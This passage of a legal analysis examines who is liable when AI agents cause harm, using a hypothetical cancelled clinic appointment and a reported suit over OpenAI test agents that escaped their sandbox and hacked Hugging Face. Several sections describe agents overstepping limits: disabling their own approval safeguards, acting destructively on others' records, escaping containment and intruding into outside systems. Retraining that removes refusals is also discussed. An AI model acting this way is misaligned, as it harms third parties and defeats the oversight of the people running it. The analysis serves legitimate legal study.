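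Judge Fuchsberg's dissent is persuasive on the facts. Two-handed controls would have cost $200 on a machine that sold for $28,000, and Reed-Prentice knew the machine couldn't do this customer's job with the gate intact. He would have upheld the verdict on negligence grounds, either because Reed-Prentice supplied the machine to a customer it knew would misuse it or because it failed to warn the workers. He cited decisions from New Jersey, California and Michigan to support treating the buyer's misuse as one factor in deciding what the manufacturer should have foreseen. A provider sued outside New York therefore can't assume *Robinson* will protect it.

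New York itself narrowed the defence in a case about a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, which was removed while a food store owned the machine. Luis Liriano, also 17 and one week into his job, caught his hand in it. According to the Second Circuit's first opinion in the case, Hobart knew that such removals were happening and had begun to put warnings about them on its grinders in 1962. This grinder had no warning. The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether a modification that defeats a design claim also defeats a claim for failure to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals answered that it does not always do so, because the reasons against making manufacturers design around later changes are weaker or absent when the victim claims only that the manufacturer should have given a warning.

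Under *Robinson*, a design claim fails if the buyer destroyed a sound safety feature, even if the manufacturer foresaw it, but that foresight helps to establish a duty to warn. The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, has allowed a claim to continue over whether a manufacturer warned adequately after learning that a customer planned to bypass its machine's safety devices. A model provider that knows people are removing its safeguards would face the same question.

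### Switching off an agent's approvals

Which of these cases applies depends on OpenClaw's defaults. In the clinic case the prompts were off by default, so the deployer removed nothing and the builder has to justify, under *Scarangella*, making them optional. If the builder had shipped OpenClaw with prompts on and the deployer had turned them off, the builder could argue that the deployer had disabled a safeguard, as in the case of the hole cut in the gate.

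Whether that argument succeeds depends on how he did it. Some frameworks have a mode that approves every action, and Anthropic's Claude Code has offered one under a command whose name begins with "dangerously". It is hard to describe choosing a mode that the builder supplied as altering the product. In the New York Appellate Division's *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, a roll of paper fell on a man driving a forklift whose overhead guard somebody had removed. The court distinguished *Robinson*, where the modification had permanently destroyed the gate's usefulness and nobody could have thought it was meant for versatility or ease of cleaning. The New York Court of Appeals later said in *Liriano* that a victim may recover for the removal of a safety feature if the manufacturer purposefully made the product usable without it.

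A built-in approve-everything mode fits that rule closely, because the builder wrote it to let an agent act without anyone's approval. The patient would still have to show that offering the mode was unreasonable. A programmer who runs an agent in a sealed test environment has good reason to use it, so the patient would do better to propose a mode that approves everything except changes to outside accounts.

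A deployer who edits OpenClaw's source code to delete the approval check is in a different position. The MIT licence permits the edit, but allowing changes to software isn't the same as designing it to run without a safeguard. The closer case is the New York Appellate Division's *Aviles v. Eagle Picher Corp* (1990), where employees had replaced a conveyor's motors and chains and put no guards over the new parts. The court declined to treat the conveyor like the forklift because the conveyor's original guard had been permanently fixed.

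An agent that can edit its own settings could disable a safeguard itself, for example by turning off approvals to finish a task. In *Robinson*, the court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for a buyer's "willful choice" to bypass a guard. If the agent changed the setting, no buyer made that choice, and a builder that left the agent able to change it would have trouble relying on the defence.

### A guard that people have reason to remove

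Peter Smith, a grape farmer, owned a tractor-driven post-hole digger. Its plastic safety shield kept breaking, and after about four years of use someone on the farm permanently removed it. A replacement would have cost $40 and taken at most half an hour to fit. Smith lent the digger to a friend, and in 2004 it caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, and severed her right arm.

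In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a jury's $8.8 million award to the injured plaintiff. The jury had put 67% of the fault on the digger's maker and sellers, 30% on Smith, the farmer, and 3% on her stepfather. The court reasoned that *Robinson* protects the maker of a sound guard, but the jury could find that this shield was a poor one because it failed in ordinary use and its designers had never tested it against the ground. Judge Smith, dissenting, thought the farmer was plainly the one who should pay. He attributed the verdict to "soak-the-rich fact-finding" and pointed out that the digger had been safe as long as its shield stayed on.

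An approval prompt can similarly lose its effect through normal use, because people will soon switch it off if it appears for every trivial step. The builder would call that misuse, but the patient would argue that it is the ordinary result of a badly designed prompt. *Hoover* supports her if she can show how the prompt worked in normal use. Evidence that many users turned it off within days would help her, as would a competing framework whose prompts appear less often and show whose booking is at stake.

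The builder can still quote the majority's warning that owners must maintain their machines. A user who disables a clear, infrequent prompt because he is in a hurry is much more like the bead maker than the farmer.

### Training that weakens refusals

Retraining a downloadable model to refuse less is probably the closest software equivalent of cutting a hole in a safety gate. On a strict reading of *Robinson*, the patient's design claim against the model's original developer then fails, even if everyone expected such retraining. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would add its own modification rule to federal law.

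The defence has two conditions that are harder to prove for a model than for a gate. Under *Hoover*, a manufacturer seeking to end the case before trial must show that its product was not defective when sold and that the later change caused the injury. The intact gate in *Robinson* would have made the accident impossible, but a model's refusals cannot guarantee that, since the same request can produce a refusal in one run and a cancelled booking in the next.

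Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose experts replay the conversation from the clinic case many times, and the retrained model cancels the patient's appointment in 80% of runs while the original does so in 20%. If retraining only ever adds cancellations, the share of the retrained model's cancellations that it explains is

(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

A court applying the more-likely-than-not standard would conclude that retraining caused the loss. If the original model cancels in 50% of runs, the share falls to 37.5%, and the developer can't show that its own version would probably have avoided her loss. Even the 20% figure is a problem for the developer, because a model that cancels a stranger's appointment in one of five attempts is hard to call safe even before retraining.

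The purpose of the retraining matters too. Someone who retrains a model to remove its refusals has deliberately bypassed a safety feature. A company that trains the model on its own appointment records may only want better bookings. If that training weakens the refusals anyway, and the developer had invited customers to train the model this way, the patient can compare the refusals to the plastic shield that broke during ordinary digging. The developer would then have to explain whether it tested for the problem.

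Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. Under *Robinson*, courts measure a manufacturer's duty at the time the product leaves its control, but a model fine-tuned this way never leaves the provider's control. The provider runs the training, can test the result, and can refuse to serve it. I doubt a court would treat the fine-tuning as a third party's modification, even if the customer supplied all the data.

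### When another company can pass on the warning

The patient's remaining claim is that somebody should have warned the deployer. A model provider with millions of users would like to meet that duty by warning the businesses that buy from it. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case.

*California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016) describes the case of William Webb, who worked for a pipe company and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Special Electric had brokered the sale of raw asbestos from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, which made it into pipe. Special Electric never possessed the asbestos. A jury awarded Webb $900,000 against Special Electric. The trial judge set the award aside, but the California Supreme Court restored it.

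The court also adopted the *sophisticated intermediary* defence. According to the law firm bulletin Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), a supplier satisfies its duty to warn end users if it adequately warns its immediate buyer, or sells to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. In either case, it must also reasonably rely on that buyer to pass on appropriate warnings. Special Electric lost because it had not established that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb, according to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*.

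The rule would help Anthropic if the deployer were a hospital that used Claude to build a scheduling agent for its staff. The hospital has engineers and lawyers, so Anthropic could reasonably expect it to pass on warnings to the receptionists who use the agent. Anthropic would still have to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, that the agent might test a cancel command on a real patient's appointment, not just that AI models make mistakes.

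The man in the clinic case is not a sophisticated buyer, and he has no staff to warn. OpenClaw's builder is better informed, but it didn't buy Claude from Anthropic. A provider could still argue that it relied on popular frameworks to display its warnings. A written agreement under which the framework displayed them would be good evidence of this, and much stronger than a general expectation that developers read the documentation.

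### Warning about somebody else's part

OpenClaw's builder might argue that Anthropic should be the one to warn users about how Claude tends to behave. In *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered when a manufacturer must warn about a part it did not supply. Two Navy veterans had worked around ships' equipment that needed asbestos parts, and both died of cancer. The manufacturers had delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later.

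Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, held that a manufacturer has to warn users if its product requires adding a part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product that would be useless without the part counts as requiring it. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that manufacturers should have to warn only about their own products. The majority limited the *DeVries* rule to maritime law, where courts have long shown special concern for sailors, so state courts deciding the patient's claim don't have to follow it.

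New York has a similar rule on land. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litigation* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals upheld awards against Crane Co. in two cases about products used with another company's. New York Appellate Digest's *Manufacturer's Duty to Warn Extends to Joint Use of Its Product* quotes the holding, which requires a manufacturer to warn about a known and foreseeable joint use if its product needs the other one to work as intended.

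OpenClaw is useless without a model, so in that respect the framework builder resembles the maker of a pump that needs asbestos. It is less clear that the builder had reason to think the combination was likely to be dangerous when used to book appointments, because most bookings cause no injury. The patient would argue that giving any current model unsupervised access to other people's records is dangerous, and that many deployers won't realize this. The builder would reply that users understand that an agent acts for them, since that is why they install one.

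Anthropic is in a stronger position under *DeVries* because people use Claude to write and answer questions without any agent framework. Anthropic still has the ordinary duty to warn about the dangers of its own product, including any tendency to act without asking.

### The system card and the security documentation

A system card is the technical report that a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and test results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reported that the model could be "overly agentic" when it used a computer. That phrase is a poor warning to the deployer because it leaves out what could happen and what to do about it, and a person booking a doctor's appointment may well not know what it means. Even the decal on the digger in *Hoover*, which read "DANGER! SHIELD MISSING DO NOT OPERATE!", did not end the dispute over the digger's design.

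The warning's location is also a problem, because the deployer could finish set-up without opening the system card. Anthropic could have put a short notice on the page that issues API keys. The card is a better warning for a company that builds agents professionally, since its engineers can reasonably be expected to read about a model before giving it access to patients' records.

The card may be more useful to the patient than to the deployer. It is evidence that Anthropic knew about the tendency in February, two months before the gym incident, which supports her argument that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Anthropic would answer that it tested for the problem and disclosed it, as a careful company should. If courts treated every such disclosure as an admission, labs would have a reason to make their disclosures vaguer.

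OpenClaw's documentation is more concrete because it identifies the safeguards that are off by default. That matters under *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the 1999 case in which the Second Circuit upheld the jury's verdict against Hobart. The judges compared a road sign that warns of a steep grade with one that also recommends a detour. Drivers can see the hill, but they may not know about the other road. Likewise, a meat worker knows that a grinder is dangerous but may not know that a guard exists and that he can ask for one.

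By that standard the documentation helps, because it identifies the safer setting. But its guidance about sandboxes and a single "trusted operator" mainly covers how the deployer can protect his own files and accounts from the agent or from intruders. A reader could follow it carefully and never learn that his agent might cancel a stranger's appointment. The patient's lawyers would also need the documentation as it stood in April.

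A more useful warning would appear in the wizard when the user connects a model. It would say that the agent may change or cancel other people's things, sometimes irreversibly, and offer to have the agent ask before each change. A builder who implemented this would have written most of an approval prompt.

### Why a warning does little for a bystander

According to the New York Appellate Division, the duty to warn extends to people whom the lack of a warning exposes to a foreseeable and reasonable risk of harm. The patient can therefore sue over a missing warning, but a warning could have protected her only through the deployer. A notice addressed to patients would be useless because they would have to call the clinic every day to check that they still had their appointments.

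She must also deal with causation. Hobart argued that nothing showed a warning would have changed anyone's behaviour. The Second Circuit held that when a defendant's negligence strongly tends to cause the kind of injury that followed, the plaintiff has shown enough, and the defendant must then produce evidence that the negligence did not cause this injury. Anthropic or OpenClaw's builder might have such evidence, because Liriano's own hand was at risk, whereas the deployer would have gained an earlier appointment and someone else would have borne the harm. But in the gym incident, Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he heard about it, which suggests that a deployer like him might well have accepted a prompt.

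The Restatement's commentary recognises that warnings fail when they don't reach users, or when users are inattentive or have too little reason to obey. It therefore requires a reasonable safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. Deployers who endanger strangers are a good example of users in the last group. In New York, however, *Scarangella* can excuse a manufacturer when a well-informed buyer refuses an optional safety device, but the set-up wizard's typical user is unlikely to meet that test.

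The earlier made-up figures for the clinic case illustrate how much more a default setting can save than a warning. The expected loss was $2 per booking task, and an approval prompt would prevent half of it. If a warning persuades one deployer in ten to switch the prompt on, the average saving is ten cents per task. If the builder turns the prompt on for everyone and seven in ten leave it on, the saving is 70 cents. Each task with a prompt costs ten cents in interruptions, so the default adds about six cents per task compared with the warning. The builder would need a strong reason to prefer the warning.

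A warning is a reasonable response to some dangers. A provider cannot remove the ability to cancel appointments from a model that receptionists also use, so clear instructions on permissions may be the best it can do. A developer of downloadable weights can also do little more than warn after release, so the patient would focus on what the developer could have done before release, such as testing how easily ordinary retraining undoes the model's refusals.

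## Negligence when no human chose the harmful act

A product claim over the missing approval prompt may fail because OpenClaw's builder sells nothing, and one over Claude's behaviour may fail if a court considers Claude a sound component. The patient can still plead negligence against all three parties. But negligence concerns what people did, and nobody decided to cancel her appointment. The deployer asked for an earlier slot, Anthropic's staff had probably never heard of the clinic, and OpenClaw's contributors had already finished their code. She therefore has to trace her injury to an earlier careless decision, such as releasing a model without checking how it treats other people's bookings.

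### Who owed the patient a duty of care

American courts generally start from the rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. The deployer has little basis for disputing this duty, since he let an agent act on a booking system that other patients use.

Anthropic might argue that the case is about controlling someone else. The law usually doesn't require one person to stop another from causing harm unless they have a special relationship, such as the one between a prison and its inmates. Plaintiffs can try to get around this by showing that a company knew about a particular danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a negligence suit in which a victim says OpenAI acknowledged her abuse notice as "extremely serious and troubling" but still didn't restrict the user's account. The patient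 couldn't have sent such a notice, because she didn't know the agent existed. But she arguably doesn't need one, because the deployer did nothing that called for restraint and the harmful command came from a model that Anthropic had built.

OpenClaw's builder could ask for an exception on policy grounds. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California's Supreme Court listed the considerations that can justify one, including the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community, and the cost and availability of insurance. These would help an unpaid volunteer more than a foundation with a full-time staff. The court also listed foreseeability, which would count against any builder who knew that people were giving the agent their logins.

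### Proving carelessness

A court would compare the deployer with a reasonable person in his position, not with a security engineer. He gave a vague instruction and accepted the default settings. That looks more careless for a medical booking than for a gym class, and more so after August 2026, when the Australian notice on the gym incident told individuals to review what their agents do to other users.

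The claim against OpenClaw's builder would concern the decision to let the agent run commands without asking. The documentation describes that setting openly, so the builder would have to defend it as reasonable and couldn't call it an oversight. The claim against Anthropic depends on what it did after it noticed overly eager behaviour in February. The patient would want to know whether Anthropic tested the model on tasks that put strangers' interests at risk, what fixes it considered, and why it thought the model was ready.

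Most of the evidence belongs to other people.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Booking system log | Clinic or its software supplier | When the cancellation happened and which login sent it |
| Messages to the agent and its settings | Deployer | What he asked for and whether he had changed the defaults |
| Session transcript | Deployer, and Anthropic for as long as it keeps API traffic | Whether Claude had reason to think the appointment was someone else's |
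| Test results, incident reports and release decisions | Anthropic | What the company knew and which fixes it rejected |
| Code history and public bug reports | Anyone can read them | When the builder learned of the danger and why it kept the default |
| Medical records | Patient and her doctors | Whether the delay caused the damage |

The patient has to collect these roughly in order, because at first she knows only that her appointment is gone. She can identify the deployer from the clinic's log, then learn from the deployer's transcript that the agent ran on Claude and OpenClaw. By then OpenClaw's 30-day audit entries will probably have expired. American courts require a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, but that was in a copyright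 suit by *The New York Times*, which, unlike the patient, knew from the beginning whom to sue.

She may also need Anthropic to preserve the model itself. Her experts can replay the conversation only while that version of Claude exists, and providers routinely retire old versions.

### Whether more care would have saved the appointment

Carelessness alone isn't enough. The patient must also show that she would probably have kept her appointment if the defendant had taken the precaution. The earlier invented figures show how she could win on carelessness and lose here. If OpenClaw's builder had turned the approval prompt on by default, seven deployers in ten would have left it on, and the prompt would have stopped half of the injuries that their agents would otherwise have caused. The chance that the safer default would have saved any one patient is

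0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

The precaution is still clearly worth its cost. But a jury relying on these figures alone would have to conclude that this patient would probably have lost her appointment anyway.

Evidence about this particular deployer can change the result. If he never altered a default, he would presumably have left the prompt on, which raises the chance to 50%, just short of more likely than not. If he testifies that he would never knowingly have cancelled a sick stranger's appointment, the remaining doubt is whether the prompt would have shown him whose appointment it was. A jury may discount that testimony because it makes him look decent and moves blame to the builder. In New York, the patient could also argue from the meat-grinder case, where the Second Circuit made the manufacturer produce evidence that its failure to warn had made no difference.

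Against Anthropic, she must show that a more careful company's version of Claude would probably have stopped and asked. Against the deployer, she must show that a better instruction would have prevented the harm, although Singapore's guidance warns that agents may bypass or forget instructions. She doesn't have to prove that any defendant was the only cause, and a jury could find that all three caused the harm.

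### Whether something broke the chain

A defendant can be careless, cause an injury and still not be liable if the injury falls outside the risks that made the conduct careless. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so Anthropic could be liable without foreseeing this clinic or this illness. But the patient would describe the risk as "an agent damages something that belongs to a stranger", while Anthropic would describe it as "an agent cancels an appointment and a disease gets worse". The broader the description a court accepts, the better her chances. The deployer has the weakest argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because he knew that the other people on the waiting list were patients.

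An *intervening cause* is an event that follows the defendant's carelessness and helps cause the injury. It becomes a *superseding cause*, which relieves the defendant of liability, only if it is so extraordinary or so independent that holding the defendant responsible would be unfair. New York's highest court gave the standard illustration in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980). A driver who had failed to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into a poorly protected roadworks site and struck a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court upheld the contractor's liability because proper barriers should have prevented exactly this danger, a car entering the site. Two years earlier, the same court had excused a car rental company whose customer was struck by another car while trying to close a faulty boot lid. The customer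 had been standing in an ordinary parking space, and a lid that won't shut doesn't make that kind of collision more likely.

In the clinic case, the events that might break the chain are the framework's settings, the deployer's instruction and the model's own action.

OpenClaw's settings are a weak reason to shift liability from Anthropic to the framework's builder. Anthropic would point out that the framework ran the command without anyone's confirmation, but frameworks are built to carry out tool calls, and Anthropic trains Claude to write them. The case for shifting liability would be stronger if the builder had secretly disabled a confirmation step that the provider required.

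The vague instruction is no better as a defense for Anthropic or the builder. People install agents to avoid spelling out every step, so vague requests are among the dangers a careful design has to address. If the deployer had told the agent to cancel whoever stood in his way, both companies could argue that his deliberate wrong superseded any carelessness of theirs. That argument could still fail if deliberate misuse by users was one of the dangers the companies should have guarded against.

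Claude's action came last, and both the deployer and the builder would like to call it extraordinary. But the doctrine mostly concerns human choices and natural events, and it has never treated a program's malfunction as a stranger's free decision, as it might treat a burglary. The argument is circular for Anthropic, because a careful developer is supposed to control the model's conduct. It is stronger for the deployer, who need not have guarded against the harm if ordinary users had no reason to expect an agent to remove other people. His argument depends on what he could foresee, so it gets weaker with each publicised incident.

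The clinic's missing authorisation check probably doesn't break the chain of causation either. Under the 1965 Restatement, a third party's failure to prevent a harm ordinarily doesn't excuse the person whose conduct led to it.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, wrote part of this into statute by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

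The legislature acted even though the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant using the defence successfully. In the closest case it cited, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had promised a passenger a bereavement discount he couldn't get. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

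The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut their evidence. Floor amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

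AB 316 forbids an argument that differs only slightly from ones it permits. Anthropic's lawyer could not tell a San Francisco jury that Claude acted on its own and that the company therefore isn't responsible. But the lawyer could say that Anthropic tested Claude thoroughly and that no reasonable tester would have predicted an experiment on a live booking, so a good defence team will argue that instead. The law does rule out the claim that the model's action was itself a superseding cause. A jury presumably can't assign Claude a share of the fault either, because Claude is neither a person nor an entity in the ordinary legal sense.

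The statute clearly covers Anthropic, which developed Claude, and the deployer, who used it. Whether it covers OpenClaw's builder is less clear. The definition requires a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which the framework can't do without a model. The builder could argue that it never developed, modified or used any AI. The patient would answer that the relevant system is the working agent and that the builder developed a large part of it. Her answer fits the purpose of the law better, but no court seems to have decided the point. Losing on this point would do little harm to her case, because the builder would then be free to make an argument that is already suspect under ordinary causation law.

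### Letting a jury infer carelessness from a malfunction

AB 316 removes a defence but does not help the patient prove that Anthropic was careless. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would help, starting from the argument that expert witnesses are hard to find. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Many outside specialists used to work for them, may still own their shares, or depend on them for access to the models. A victim with a good claim might therefore struggle to find a qualified expert willing to explain the evidence to a jury.

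The next premise is that negligence law already has a remedy for this kind of problem. *Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. The older version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to separate the AI cases that suggest a careless developer from those that don't. The newer version requires that such accidents ordinarily happen because a class of actors that includes the defendant was negligent. It works better but gives judges little guidance on when that requirement is met.

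Ramakrishnan would supply that guidance by borrowing the idea of a malfunction from product liability. A model would malfunction if it did something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, or if it violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by outsiders. Proof of the malfunction would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness but wouldn't have to.

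The patient would probably qualify. She had a clear expectation that another patient's software would leave her appointment alone, and anyone who deliberately deleted it would have done something seriously wrong. The rule would also pressure Anthropic to disclose its records, because its best rebuttal to the inference would be evidence of how carefully it had tested Claude.

One objection is that models misbehave even when their developers are careful. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Some invented figures show why this matters for the inference. Suppose one developer in five is careless, all have the same amount of business, and a careless developer's model cancels strangers' bookings three times as often as a careful one's. The share of cancellations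 that come from careless developers is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

Careless developers cause more than twice their share of the harm, but any one cancellation still probably comes from a careful developer. Inferring carelessness from misconduct is sound only where proper care makes misconduct much rarer, or where carelessness is common. That may be true of a model that urges someone to commit suicide, which is one of Ramakrishnan's examples. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it is true of cancelled bookings.

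Agents assembled from parts raise another difficulty. Ramakrishnan's proposal is mainly about developers, but an agent's misconduct may come from the framework. Dropping the control requirement makes this problem worse, because control was the old way of connecting an accident to one defendant. The patient could cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court let him use *res ipsa loquitur* against the doctors and nurses together, so each of them had to explain what had happened. Like him, the patient did not know what was happening, while several defendants had the relevant knowledge. But the hospital staff were working together on a patient in their care, whereas Anthropic, OpenClaw's contributors and the deployer had never met her and barely dealt with one another.

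Whether an act counts as a malfunction also depends on facts the model may not have had. Cancelling appointments is part of a receptionist's job, so if nothing in the conversation showed that the booking belonged to someone else, a person in Claude's position would have made a mistake, not committed a crime. The patient would then have to rely on the safety expectation.

### Borrowing from agency law

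Under agency law, a person can be liable without having been careless. An employer pays for an employee's negligence on the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out, to analyse what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI. If a court took the comparison literally, the deployer would be the natural principal, since he gave the order and stood to benefit. He would then owe the patient full compensation, though he is probably the defendant least able to pay it.

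The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't legally be an agent. Users are liable for their own carelessness with a program, as they would be with a car.

A court could instead treat the developer as the principal, which would make Anthropic liable. Ramakrishnan sees an advantage in this, because developers would then answer for conduct that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrongful, so a court would have to decide when a model has been "negligent". It could compare the model with human professionals, but once most of them use the same model, the model's own behavior would set the standard it has to meet. If the court compared it with other AI agents, it would have to decide whether to include the framework in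 the comparison. Ramakrishnan finds no sensible reason why software written by another company should help set the standard for the model's developer. Vicarious liability would also not cover others who may have been careless, such as an outside firm that tested the model badly, because they would not be considered the model's principal.

*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law more conventionally, treating the company rather than its software as the agent. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's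 agents, so the theory would make the supplier liable for its own role, alongside any employer that is also liable.

The patient can't rely on that result directly, because her injury claims aren't based on a statute worded that way. The facts also differ. Workday sold employers a hiring service, while Anthropic sold the deployer general access to a model, and OpenClaw's builder had no continuing relationship with the deployer. A company that rents out a finished appointment-booking agent would be much more like Workday.

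### When nobody has the required intent

A person who knowingly deleted a stranger's medical appointment could face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly sends a command to a computer and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization", and damage includes making data unavailable. It also lets some victims sue, including those who suffered physical injury or whose medical care the offence disrupted.

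The patient fits those descriptions but would still lose, because the deployer did not intend any damage, and neither did Anthropic or OpenClaw's builder. Even if Claude intended damage, a court can't fine or imprison it. The Act also expressly rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design, so she can't rely on negligence instead.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This overstates the problem for the patient, because she has a bodily injury and ordinary negligence doesn't require intent. It is accurate for the gym member, because a person who deliberately pushed someone off a waitlist might have faced a claim under a hacking law, while a user who didn't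 intend what the agent did faces neither that claim nor a useful one in negligence.

A deployer's knowledge can supply the missing intent. A user who learns that the only way up a waitlist is to delete someone else's entry, and who tells the agent to go ahead, has formed the intent himself. Courts also treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge in many settings, but the test is demanding. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and accepting the defaults in a set-up wizard falls well short of that.

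Ramakrishnan would fill the gap with negligence law. Developers would owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, even when the victim loses only money. For example, a model might keep entering somebody's database, forcing the owner to spend heavily on an investigation. Tort law currently gives that owner no remedy, so the proposed duty would be based on the hacking statute.

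Part of the argument rests on leading developers' promises to governments about preventing such behaviour. The usual legal doctrine requires victims to have relied on those promises, and Ramakrishnan admits that they rarely will have. The comparison with a 2023 New York decision is more convincing. The state's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, because the bank knew or should have known about the risk. A developer is even more closely connected to its model than an employer is to an employee, because it created the model's tendencies as well as putting them to use. OpenClaw's builder created neither the model nor its tendencies, and Ramakrishnan suggests only more limited duties for others in the supply chain. Some members of Congress want to change the statutes instead.

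### The suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

A lawsuit in California may test several of these ideas. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

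Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the complaint's account of the incident. OpenAI was testing an internal model's hacking skills without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but in May they got online through a flaw in an internal software tool, and in June they gained administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part and that some of their written reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

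LASST's legal route is indirect because it wasn't the victim. California's computer crime statute mainly gives a civil claim to the owner of the computer or data, and Hugging Face hasn't joined the case. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property challenge business conduct that violates another statute. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss for a doctors' association, provided the time was separate from the litigation. LASST is seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages.

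Knowledge is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The computer crime statute covers a person who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes it. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. AB 316 doesn't obviously help with the first allegation. It stops OpenAI from pleading that its agents acted alone, but nothing in its text attributes an agent's knowledge to the company. The allegation about employees looks stronger. If OpenAI knew by 5 July that the agents had compromised the system meant to contain them, its decision to restart the tests on 7 July is a human choice that a court can judge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the allegations remain unproven.

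Dividing responsibility would be much simpler here than in the clinic case. LASST's complaint describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer", and OpenAI also decided to leave the filters off. No outside framework builder can blame the model, and no customer gave a vague instruction. The evidence was also easier to find, since OpenAI and the research non-profit METR had each published a report on the incident a month before LASST sued. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore do little to clarify the liability of a provider whose model somebody else was running. It could still matter to Anthropic if the court explained how much a company must know about its agents' misconduct to be considered a cause of it by continuing to run them. A hosted provider would face a similar argument if it kept serving a customer's agent after reports that the agent was cancelling strangers' appointments.

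## The European rules from 9 December 2026

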